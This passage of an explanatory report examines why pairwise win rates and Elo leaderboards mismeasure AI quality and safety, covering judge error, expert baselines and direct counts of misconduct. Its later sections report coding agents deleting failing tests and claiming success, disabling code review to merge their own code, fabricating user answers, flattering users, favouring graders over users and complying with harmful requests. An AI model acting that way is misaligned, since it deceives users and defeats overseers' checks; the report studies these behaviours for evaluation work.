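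Arena's strongest point is that the bias fades as new votes arrive. In the example, the 12 extra points shrink to 6 after another 2,000 votes and to about 1 after another 18,000. Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The 6 points of bias left at that stage are still nearly as large as the lead at the top of the November 2026 leaderboard. Calculating the score only from votes cast after release would remove the selection bias, but the margin of error would be wider for the first few weeks.

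The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more models. It adds that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where some of the critics work. But equal access would not remove the inflation, because a developer that submits ten variants would still have its score inflated more than a developer that submits one.

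### Reliable measurement of the wrong property

Reliability limits how valid a measurement can be. If errors are random, the correlation between a scale and any outside measure cannot exceed the square root of the scale's reliability. In Vitello and Bramley's experiment, that ceiling was about 0.91 for the adaptive scale, even after correction, and 0.84 for the scale from random pairs. Yet the adaptive scale was no better as a measure of writing, since the scale from random pairs correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the essay the judges had compared and for a different essay.

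A scale with a reliability of 0.99 can have zero correlation with the property the evaluator wants to measure, for instance if all the judges share a bias. Comparing split halves doesn't reveal such a bias, because both halves contain the same kind of judge.

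## Relating win rates to absolute quality

Even a perfectly reliable win rate from an unbiased judge does not measure how good either system is. Suppose experts mark every answer from 0 to 10. System A scores 6 on 80% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while system B always scores 5. A wins 80% of comparisons, which puts it 241 Elo points ahead, but its average mark is 4.8, slightly below B's 5.

Many other sets of marks would produce the same win rate:

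| A on 80% of prompts | A on the other 20% | B on every prompt | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 5.6 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 9.6 | 9 |

Suppose a hospital needs every answer to score at least 5. In the first two rows, only B passes, although A wins four comparisons in five. Neither system passes in the third row, and both pass in the last. Because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, each system's fitted score is the same in all four rows.

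The system that wins more often can have the lower average mark only when the margins are lopsided, as in the first row, where A wins by one mark and loses by five. If the differences between A's and B's marks were spread symmetrically around their mean, as Thurstone's normal curve implies, the system that won more often would also have the higher average. An evaluator who has only win rates can check for lopsided margins by asking experts to mark both outputs in a sample of each system's losses.

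In experiments on synthetic and real data, *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that average scores ranked models more reliably than pairwise comparisons did, but tended to underestimate strong models that make rare, large errors. Whether that counts as underestimating depends on how much harm the errors do. An occasional score of zero does little harm if an assistant suggests birthday messages, so its win rate may be the better guide. If it calculates drug doses, even its average score may give rare errors too little weight.

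### How judge error shrinks a gap

So far the judge has always picked the better output. Suppose instead that it does so only a share a of the time and errs equally often in both directions. If t is A's true win rate, the observed win rate w is

w = a × t + (1 − a) × (1 − t)

If a judge is right 80% of the time, a system with a true win rate of 70% appears to win 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, of its comparisons. Its lead shrinks from 147 Elo points to 85. Errors of this kind don't change which system is ahead, but they make every gap look smaller, and collecting more votes doesn't correct this.

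Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

t = (w + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

In the example, this is 0.42 / 0.6, or 70%. To estimate a, the evaluator has experts judge a random sample of the same pairs and measures how often the judge agrees with them.

Correcting a win rate for judge error requires a fairly large sample of expert labels. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare AI work with that of professionals. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 71.9%. That is a useful rough check, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 84%. An observed win rate of 60% would correct to 73% at the central estimate, to about 65% at the top of the interval, and to an impossible figure above 100% at the bottom. With 400 expert labels and 80% agreement, the interval for the agreement rate is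 about four points either side. An observed win rate of 62% then corrects to between 68% and 73%, before allowing for sampling error in the 62%.

The correction also assumes that the judge errs equally in both directions, which fails if the judge likes A's style. Suppose it picks A in 90% of the pairs where A is better, but picks B in only 70% of those where B is better. Its overall accuracy is still 80% when the systems are equal, yet A appears to win 60% of comparisons. The simple correction makes matters worse by raising this to 67%. The remedy is to estimate the two accuracies separately, as a_A and a_B:

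t = (w + a_B − 1) / (a_A + a_B − 1)

This gives 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%, as it should. This calculation needs more labels, since only the pairs where B is better help to estimate a_B.

The judge's accuracy also varies with how close the outputs are in quality. A single accuracy figure for a whole leaderboard will usually be too low for mismatched systems and too high for the closely matched ones at the top, so the correction there will be too small. The formula also treats the experts as always right. If they share the judge's bias toward confident answers, the corrected win rate will have it too.

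### Estimating the experts' win rate

*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) proposes a method that lets the error rate vary. Evaluators often have a cheap LLM judge score every answer, then use a few expert labels to convert those scores into expert scores. Sood argues that they should instead estimate only the rate at which experts would prefer A to B, because a judge may order answers reasonably well even when its scores mean little.

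The method starts with the difference Z between the judge's scores for A's and B's answers to the same prompt. On the prompts that experts have labelled, the evaluator fits a curve m(Z) for the probability that the experts prefer A. Applying this curve to all N prompts and averaging gives the estimate:

expert win rate = (m(Z₁) + m(Z₂) + … + m(Z_N)) / N

In Sood's example data, where scores run from 0 to 1, the fitted curve gives a 50% chance of winning when scores are equal, 60% with a lead of 0.1, and 89% with a lead of 0.5. A direct pairwise verdict that includes the strength of the preference can replace the difference in scores.

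The judge's raw scores were a poor measure. GPT-4.1-nano, the cheap judge, scored 480 answers, and GPT-5 stood in for the expert. The judge gave 61% of the answers exactly 0.85, and its scores correlated with GPT-5's at only 0.39. When Sood compared answers in pairs, the two models scored the same answer higher 73.6% of the time, excluding ties. However, these pairs mixed answers to different prompts and used each answer many times.

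A smaller test compared answers to the same prompt. The judge called 23 of the 49 pairs ties and was right on 22 of the other 26, or 84.6%. But 18 of those 26 pairs included a system set up to be unhelpful, and the judge got all 18 right. It got four of the remaining eight right, the rate expected from guessing. The test therefore offers little support for using this judge to compare systems of similar quality, where evaluators most need help.

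Sood's method still requires the curve to hold for the systems and prompts the evaluator applies it to. If the judge scores a new model 0.1 too high because of its style, a curve fitted to older models will not correct the error. Sood suggests adding features such as length and topic to the curve, and refitting it on different parts of the labelled sample so that the margin of error includes uncertainty about the curve. The result is still relative, and Sood accepts that a safety threshold needs an absolute measure.

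### Anchors and pass marks

An evaluator can get an absolute measure by mixing anchors, which are outputs of known quality, into the comparisons. Suppose pharmacists have already agreed on marks out of 10 for a set of answers about drug interactions. The evaluator adds these answers to the comparisons without telling the judges, then rates all the answers on one Elo scale. If answers marked 6 end up around 1,000 points and answers marked 8 around 1,200, a new answer at 1,150 would get a mark of roughly 7.5. The anchors should span the range of quality being measured, because a line fitted only to good answers can't reliably predict the marks of bad ones.

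Exam researchers use a cheaper version, known as simplified pairs, to link two scales that already exist. An exam board needs it when this year's paper may be harder than last year's, so that the same mark no longer represents the same standard. Judges see one script from each year, with the marks hidden, and pick the better one. The analyst then relates their choices to the difference in marks. Suppose the fit is

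log-odds that this year's script wins = 0.3 + 0.06 × (this year's mark − last year's mark)

When the marks are equal, this year's script wins about 57% of the time, so this year's paper was harder. The two scripts are evenly matched when this year's mark is five lower, so a pass mark of 60 last year corresponds to 55 this year. No script has to appear more than once, because the marks already place the scripts within each year and the comparisons only have to estimate the offset between years.

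An AI evaluator could carry a pass mark from an old set of prompts to a harder one in the same way, if both sets of answers have marks. But the judges would have to compare answers to different questions, and may mistake the difficulty of a question for the quality of the answer. The example also assumes that the offset is the same for weak and strong scripts.

A third approach sets a pass mark on the fitted scale. Experts pass or fail a sample of the outputs that judges have compared, and the analyst estimates how the chance of passing rises with the latent score. If half the outputs scoring 1,100 pass and 95% of those scoring 1,300 do, a cautious hospital could choose 1,300 as its pass mark. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026) has the right kind of data for this approach, with 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences from practising lawyers on the same 30 legal tasks.

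A pass mark of this kind applies to individual outputs. A system's score pools its results over many prompts, so a system above 1,300 can still produce outputs that fail, as A did on a fifth of its prompts. The evaluator should report the share of a system's outputs that pass. The mark also has to be based on a written standard, because voters' idea of what is acceptable changes over time, as the rise in "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena showed. If new judges or prompts stretch the scale, 1,300 no longer corresponds to the same quality, and the experts have to check it again.

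### Professionals as the yardstick

Comparing a model with a qualified human is appealing because readers already have some idea of what professional work is like. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's evaluation of this kind, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks, which took them about seven hours on average. Each task includes a request and the professional's finished work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour.

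Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested in 2025, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Much stronger models have appeared since, but interpreting newer results still requires knowing how the score works.

The headline figure of 47.6% counts a tie as a full success, so parity is above 50% whenever there are ties. If 10% of comparisons are ties, two equally good workers would each win or tie 55% of the time. With that many ties, 47.6% would mean 37.6% wins and 52.4% losses, or a win rate of 42.6% if each tie counts as half a win.

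Grader error also raises the win rate of the weaker side. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If they err independently and equally often, each picks the better work about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² is roughly 0.71. By the formula above, GPT-5's reported win rate of 39% would then correspond to a true rate of about 33%. This correction fails for the older GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%. With graders who err 18% of the time, even a model whose work was always worse would win 18% of the time. Unless ties were common, the experts must have made fewer mistakes on these lopsided pairs, so the same error rate shouldn't be applied to every model.

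A win rate of 50% against a professional, with ties counted as half, means that an expert is as likely to prefer the model's work as the professional's on a task from this set. The two may still differ on individual tasks. A model could win nearly everything in one occupation and lose nearly everything in another, and *GDPval*'s results did vary widely between occupations. Win rates were also higher on tasks of up to two hours than on longer ones. The model's average quality may also differ from the professional's, for the same reason as in the example of A and B.

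A win rate also doesn't measure how much of the work is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of the work on which GPT-5 had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In about 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. Most of the rest rated it acceptable but weaker. If GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons and everything that didn't lose was usable, then a rough estimate is that 18% of its work was unusable and 82% was usable, even though its win rate was only 39%. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report the same ratings for professionals' losing work, so it is unclear whether people would have failed less often.

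Equal preference on these tasks is even weaker evidence that a model can do the job. The requests spelled out what was wanted, and the model had one attempt with no chance to ask questions. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out context such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. The person who wrote each request also did the work used as the human baseline, and probably knew best what the request required. Having a second professional do each task would show how a competent outsider scores. If outsiders won only 45% of comparisons against the original work, a model that won 50% would be ahead of them.

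The choice of tasks matters at least as much. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web development, and human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index was released. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. That is still far below the 47.6% that Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, achieved on *GDPval*, so "as good as a professional" means little unless the evaluator names the tasks.

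### Checking against an answer key

Where questions have known answers, researchers can test whether comparisons rank models correctly, and the results are encouraging. Remeli and Hardt took five benchmarks with answer keys, removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and had LLM judges compare free-form answers without seeing the key. They fitted Bradley-Terry scores for 10 to 27 models per benchmark and compared the resulting ranking with the models' accuracy. As a baseline, they asked each judge to mark single answers right or wrong, also without the key.

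The table gives the agreement as Kendall's τ. SimpleQA, which consists of hard factual questions, is one of the five benchmarks.

| Judge | Comparisons, mean of five | Single verdicts, mean of five | Comparisons, SimpleQA | Single verdicts, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| o3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.48 |
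| Gemma 3 27B | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

A τ of 0.79 means that comparisons put about nine in ten pairs of models in the right order. Most strikingly, gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the SimpleQA questions itself, yet its comparisons ordered nearly four in five pairs correctly. With strong judges, judging answers one at a time worked about as well as comparing them, or slightly better. The main reason to use comparisons is therefore that they are safer when the judge's quality is unknown, though Gemma is an exception.

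Remeli and Hardt made the ranking somewhat easier by dropping models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another model's. When they put these models back for one benchmark, τ fell only from 0.85 to 0.82, so dropping them doesn't explain the result.

A ranking can order models correctly even when all of them perform poorly. On SimpleQA, the three most accurate models were right on only 45–54% of the questions they attempted. Remeli and Hardt acknowledge that their method can't detect "collective incompetence".

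The result is also hard to extend to properties that have no answer key. Remeli and Hardt asked judges which answer they were more confident was correct, then checked correctness, whereas Arena's voters choose by whatever criteria they like. A judge can also test a maths answer by working through the problem, but can't tell from a finished report whether the model ran the tests it describes.

Judges may also have used signs of general ability, such as the absence of echo, to rank models whose answers they couldn't check. Indeed, τ was still 0.68 when Remeli and Hardt kept only pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. Relying on such signs could mislead judges about honesty, because a more able model may also be better at making a false claim convincing.

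The SimpleQA comparisons can't show whether judges reward a model for admitting it doesn't know a fact, which would have been some evidence about honesty. Remeli and Hardt left out pairs in which either model had declined to answer, and some Claude models declined on as many as 62% of questions. When judging single answers, Phi-4 marked 76.7% of those that made no attempt as incorrect, which gives some reason to doubt that judges reward such admissions. This also pushed cautious models down Phi-4's ranking and helps explain the −0.48.

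### A fixed standard of work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task has a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and the score is the share that the model's work meets. At 100%, Epoch would be content to hand the task over to the model.

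In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% still means a failed task, since a manager would reject the work or send it back. The missing requirements may be the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader who compared only the finished write-ups could easily have missed the mistake. Models can meet the standard on some tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and now partly automates that step.

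A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported on six models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two newer models, roughly tie at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one relative score. Graded by hand against the work standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

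The index isn't built from pairwise votes, so this is not a direct test of win rates, but its scores have the same limitation as a leaderboard's. Fable 5.2's 174 points were a record when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported them in *The Epoch Brief*, but the score doesn't show whether Epoch could use the model's work. Epoch's tasks are a small sample from one employer, so the 17-point gap may not hold elsewhere. The failure to meet the standard is less likely to be an artifact of averaging, because every model fell short on every task.

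Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. Letting a model compare AI work with an employee's would have been faster than grading by hand, but on these tasks it would have made the models look closer to the standard than they were.

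## Failures of alignment that win rates miss

Even a strict standard for finished work can miss what a system did along the way, such as deleting files without permission. Win rates miss such failures because some are too rare to affect the score, some leave no trace in what the judge sees, and some make the judge like the output more.

### Rare failures

Suppose systems A and B are equal except that A fails badly on one prompt in 1,000, perhaps by revealing someone's password, and loses each of those comparisons. A wins half of the rest, so its win rate is 0.999 × 50%, or 49.95%. To tell this from 50%, an evaluator needs a 95% margin of error no wider than 0.05 percentage points:

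n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.0005)² ≈ 3.8 million comparisons

The evaluator needs about 7.8 million votes for an 80% chance of a clear result. Arena's text leaderboard held 9.2 million votes in November 2026, or about 43,000 per model. With 43,000 votes, the margin of error is nine times as wide as the gap the evaluator is trying to detect.

The number is so large because chance variation in ordinary wins and losses hides the failures. In 3.8 million comparisons, A fails about 3,800 times. It would have lost half of those comparisons anyway, so the failures add only about 1,900 losses. Luck alone can shift the losses of a perfectly safe system by that much in either direction.

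An evaluator who tests A alone and counts bad failures doesn't have this problem, because ordinary answers add nothing to the count. If A fails at rate f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about 5% when f is 0.1% and n is 3,000. So an evaluator who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

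| How often A fails | A's win rate | Comparisons for a margin as small as the gap | Failure-free trials that rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49.5% | 38,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.95% | 3.8 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49.995% | 380 million | 30,000 |

If a failure becomes ten times rarer, direct testing takes ten times as many trials and pairwise comparison takes a hundred times as many judgments.

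Even unlimited votes wouldn't identify the problem. A win rate of 49.95% could come from a system that leaks passwords or from a safe one whose prose is very slightly duller. If judges preferred A in 50.1% of ordinary comparisons, A would still beat B overall, even counting the comparisons in which A leaked passwords.

The rule of three also holds only if the trials resemble the situations the claim is about and someone recognises a failure when it happens. Three thousand everyday requests reveal little about how a system responds to a determined fraudster, which is why many evaluators test dangerous situations far more often than they occur in ordinary use.

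### Failures the judge can't see

A judge who reads two final answers doesn't learn what the agents did to produce them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a set of software tests. One test kept failing, so the agent deleted it. It noted the deletion in its private reasoning, then told the user that the tests had been "converted", with a green tick.

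In another of Transluce's examples, a project's settings required someone to review new code before it entered the main version. The agent switched the requirement off, merged its own code and switched the requirement back on. It told the user only that the automatic checks had passed and that it was merging. In a third example, an agent asked its user sixteen questions, but a broken tool returned only empty replies. The agent made up the answers and saved them as the user's decisions.

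These agents would do well in a comparison based on final messages. An honest agent that wrote "I removed one test because I couldn't convert it" might well lose to the one that claimed complete success, for the same reason that examiners marked down blank answers more than wrong ones.

Hiding errors can raise a model's rating substantially. Suppose models A and B are each wrong on 20% of prompts, independently of each other. The judge notices all of B's errors but only half of A's, prefers an answer with no noticed error to one with a noticed error, and otherwise picks at random. A then wins 55% of comparisons, even though both models are wrong equally often. This gives A a lead of about 35 Elo points, roughly the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

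Whether training on human approval teaches models to hide errors is less certain than it once seemed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on reading and programming tasks with rewards based on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether answers were correct. Training made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading task and 18% on the programming task.

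Other researchers later reported serious bugs in the code that had made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. The study is therefore better evidence of what a badly designed reward can do than of what ordinary training does.

Højmark and colleagues studied a related tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). During reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model might learn to do what its users want or whatever it expects the grader to reward, and the two look identical as long as users and grader agree. To separate them, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers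 wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader rewarded.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises the finding as models favouring the grader over user instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership as reinforcement learning goes on. The run had no safety training and the researchers planted the conflicting beliefs, so the experiment doesn't measure how often released models behave this way. It still matters for interpreting win rates because a judge in a pairwise comparison is a kind of grader. If a model has learned to work out what graders reward, its win rate partly measures that skill, and its behaviour may change when it expects no grader.

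Apollo's pilot is one attempt to examine more than models' outputs. Six of its researchers are to spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. They plan to study training and internal use as well as tests, and to investigate whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

Some ways of showing a judge more take less effort. Arena reported in November 2026 that judging improved when AI agents operated the applications they were assessing. A judge that uses an application will find buttons that don't work, but it won't detect that the agent that built the application deleted a failing test unless it also gets the log.

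### Failures the judge likes

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that the update had looked good before launch in both the standard evaluations and the A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

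An A/B test measures which version people like, so it has the same limitation as a vote, even though it doesn't put two answers side by side. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training as an extra reward, which OpenAI thought had weakened another reward that had been limiting sycophancy. User approval therefore helped cause the sycophancy, as well as helping the model pass its tests.

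The backlash shows that people dislike some kinds of flattery, at least once it becomes obvious, but milder forms do seem to win approval. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a mistaken belief over a correct answer.

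In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments, participants who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

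These ratings were of single conversations, so they don't show whether people would still choose the flattering answer if they saw a frank one beside it. They might notice the flattery and discount it. LLM judges, however, did worse when comparing answers. In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, flattering rewrites changed the judges' comparisons far more often than their scores.

Corrections like the one for length don't help much with flattery, because measuring flattery in an answer requires knowing what the user believes and whether it is true.

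Sycophancy is easier to measure with a controlled test. The evaluator asks a factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion included, and checks whether the answer changes to match that opinion. If a model answers 200 questions correctly in the neutral version but switches to the user's answer on 30 of them in the other, its sycophancy rate is 15%. This rate can be interpreted without comparing the model to another, and it doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

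Factual accuracy needs a similar check because voters can prefer answers that contain errors. In July 2026 Arena introduced a leaderboard that accounts for both factual accuracy and preference. Popularity can still make up for errors in a combined ranking, so a reader who cares about honesty needs the accuracy figures separately.

### Scoring sessions instead of pairs

Arena itself gave up pairwise votes when it began ranking agents in June 2026. On Agent Arena, a user gives an agent a job, such as building a website or debugging a program, and the site picks the underlying model at random. Arena then scores each session separately and estimates how much each model changes the result:

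effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome across a baseline mix of models

If users confirmed success on 62% of tasks with one model and 57% across the mix of models, that model's effect would be +5 points. Random assignment makes this comparison fair because no model gets easier users or tasks on average.

At launch, the overall ranking averaged five signals. Three came from users: whether they marked the task a success, whether they praised more often than they complained, and whether they accepted the agent's attempts to correct mistakes. The other two came from the session's log: how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

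Arena's agent ranking dropped the pairwise vote, but it can still reward false claims of success. An agent that deletes a failing test and announces success will probably win approval from a user who doesn't check. Arena found such cases in its own data and calls them "bluffing", because the agent could have disclosed unfinished work but presented it as complete. It describes bluffing as rarer than openly leaving something undone, but more consequential. A false claim of success can't improve the two signals from the log, but those mostly measure competence. The effects are also relative to the mix of models, so, like Elo scores, they have no pass mark. Arena replaced this ranking with a revised Agent Arena Index in November 2026 to make the scores clearer.

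Arena's Alignment Index, from October 2026, is closer to a measure of misconduct. It compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. According to Arena, alignment improved from one generation of models to the next, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. But even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they never ran. The index averages about 3,300 sessions per model. With that many sessions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the rate of any failure that never appears, provided the detection method doesn't miss it.

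### Asking for something a model should refuse

Some failures are too rare to measure in ordinary sessions, so evaluators provoke them. Arena did this for a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models, published on 3 December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) that Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and picked 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena gave each model every request five times in a sandbox without internet access, and other models graded whether it had actually helped.

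On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the US company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. The models helped with fraud more often (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%).

Differences this large could easily be invisible in a win rate. If the 735 requests were all the dangerous ones in the 180,000 conversations, they made up 0.4% of the total, and a model that complied with 15% of them would do so in about six conversations in 10,000. Those conversations might not lower its win rate, because a person who asks for help with a scam will probably vote for the model that helps.

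Over five runs of each request, models complied at least once with an average of 28.8% of requests, and M3.1 Flash did so with 68.3%. A single run of each request would have missed some of these cases. If every M3.1 Flash run had carried the same independent 44.2% chance of compliance, its figure would have been about 95%, so the model must have tended to accept some requests and reliably refused others. As with repeated votes on one prompt, its 3,675 runs therefore contain less information than 3,675 different requests would.

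In 29.5% of cases, the logs showed that a model had taken some action before it finally refused. A judge who read only the last message would have counted these late refusals as good behaviour. Models were also much more likely to comply if they began by calling a tool (26.9% of runs) than if they began by replying in words (2.1%).

A model that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate, so that rate needs to be read alongside how often the model answers harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new test of whether models still refuse when prompts use common tricks to get around refusals.

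### Counting misconduct in real work

Transluce counted two kinds of misconduct in 8,600 real coding sessions, most from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff's use of coding agents. "Overselling" means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the work without the user's permission, for example by disabling a test or skipping a required review. Under the rubric, each session is scored at its worst point, so misconduct counts even if the agent later undoes the damage.

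An LLM judge read each transcript, including the tool outputs and any recorded reasoning, and decided whether the behaviour was present and whether it was severe. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Fable expand a short description of each behaviour into a detailed rubric, which they rewrote by hand. They tested each rubric on 100 random sessions and revised it after checking the severe verdicts. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every severe verdict, reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again. Claude Opus 5 did the final judging.

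| Severe cases | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

A rate of 1.9% is about 95 sessions. At that rate, a company that runs 10,000 coding sessions a week could expect around 190 of them to involve severe monitor evasion. The company can act on that estimate, which a win rate could not have provided.

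### How direct counts go wrong

The table also shows that a direct count depends heavily on the sample. The same judge, with the same rubric, found a problem in one session in 50 in SWE-chat and in almost none of the sessions from Transluce's staff. The staff may have used better models or given clearer instructions, or their sessions may have included fewer formal checks to evade. A session with no review step can't contain an evaded review, so a rate per session partly measures how many users set up reviews. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat, possibly because that user had written detailed review rules that the agents could break.

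For similar reasons, Transluce warns readers not to compare models on its data. Each model worked on a different, non-random part of the sessions. A model that people use for risky changes to live systems has more chances to do harm than one they use for small scripts. Agent Arena's random assignment removes this problem, but only for the kinds of work that people bring to Arena.

The classifier also makes errors, and these distort the measured failure rate more when failures are rare. Suppose 0.1% of sessions contain a real failure, and a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging only 0.5% of the clean sessions. In 100,000 sessions, it will flag 90 real failures and about 500 clean sessions. The measured rate is then 0.59%, about six times the true one. Two models that behave identically could also get different rates because the classifier makes more errors on one model's writing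 style. People can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged session. Finding the ten missed failures is harder, because someone would have to read a large sample of the 99,410 sessions that the classifier passed.

Some misconduct is hard to catch even with the full log. Transluce's judges had trouble with lies of omission, such as declaring code ready to merge without mentioning that a required review never took place, because detecting them means checking the whole transcript for something that isn't there. The researchers also chose not to measure laziness, because it is difficult to prove that an agent could have done more. *Pressure Reveals Character* faced the same difficulty with its prepared scenarios. It used an AI system for scoring and checked the verdicts against human judges, but acknowledges that both can be unreliable or biased when judging behaviour.

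Another weakness of prepared tests is that models may recognise them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which would make the measured failure rate too low.

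Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or another obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in tests of these decisions than when they faced similar ones in real use.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the success rate in opposite directions. For example, an agent that mistook a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work. The gaps were also largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess. A failure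 rate from a prepared test could therefore be too high or too low, and it is hard to know which without data from real use.

Sessions from real work largely avoid the problem of models recognising tests, though they contain few of the dangerous situations that a prepared test can supply. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers search for bad behaviour. It also sets out the weaknesses of each method, which differ enough that agreement between the methods would be stronger evidence than a good result from any one. For example, if a model never deletes files without permission in 3,000 prepared tests and monitors find no case in 3,000 real sessions, test recognition alone can't explain the result.

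### Where comparison still helps

Counting failures above a threshold gives them all equal weight. Under Transluce's rubric, a session is severe if the consequences were serious or the conduct was flagrant. The session in which the agent invented its user's decisions was severe because of the conduct, although the file it saved was easy to remove. The session in which the agent disabled the review requirement was severe on both grounds, since its unreviewed code went live. Few people would consider the two equally bad, but it is hard to rate either on a scale of 1 to 10.

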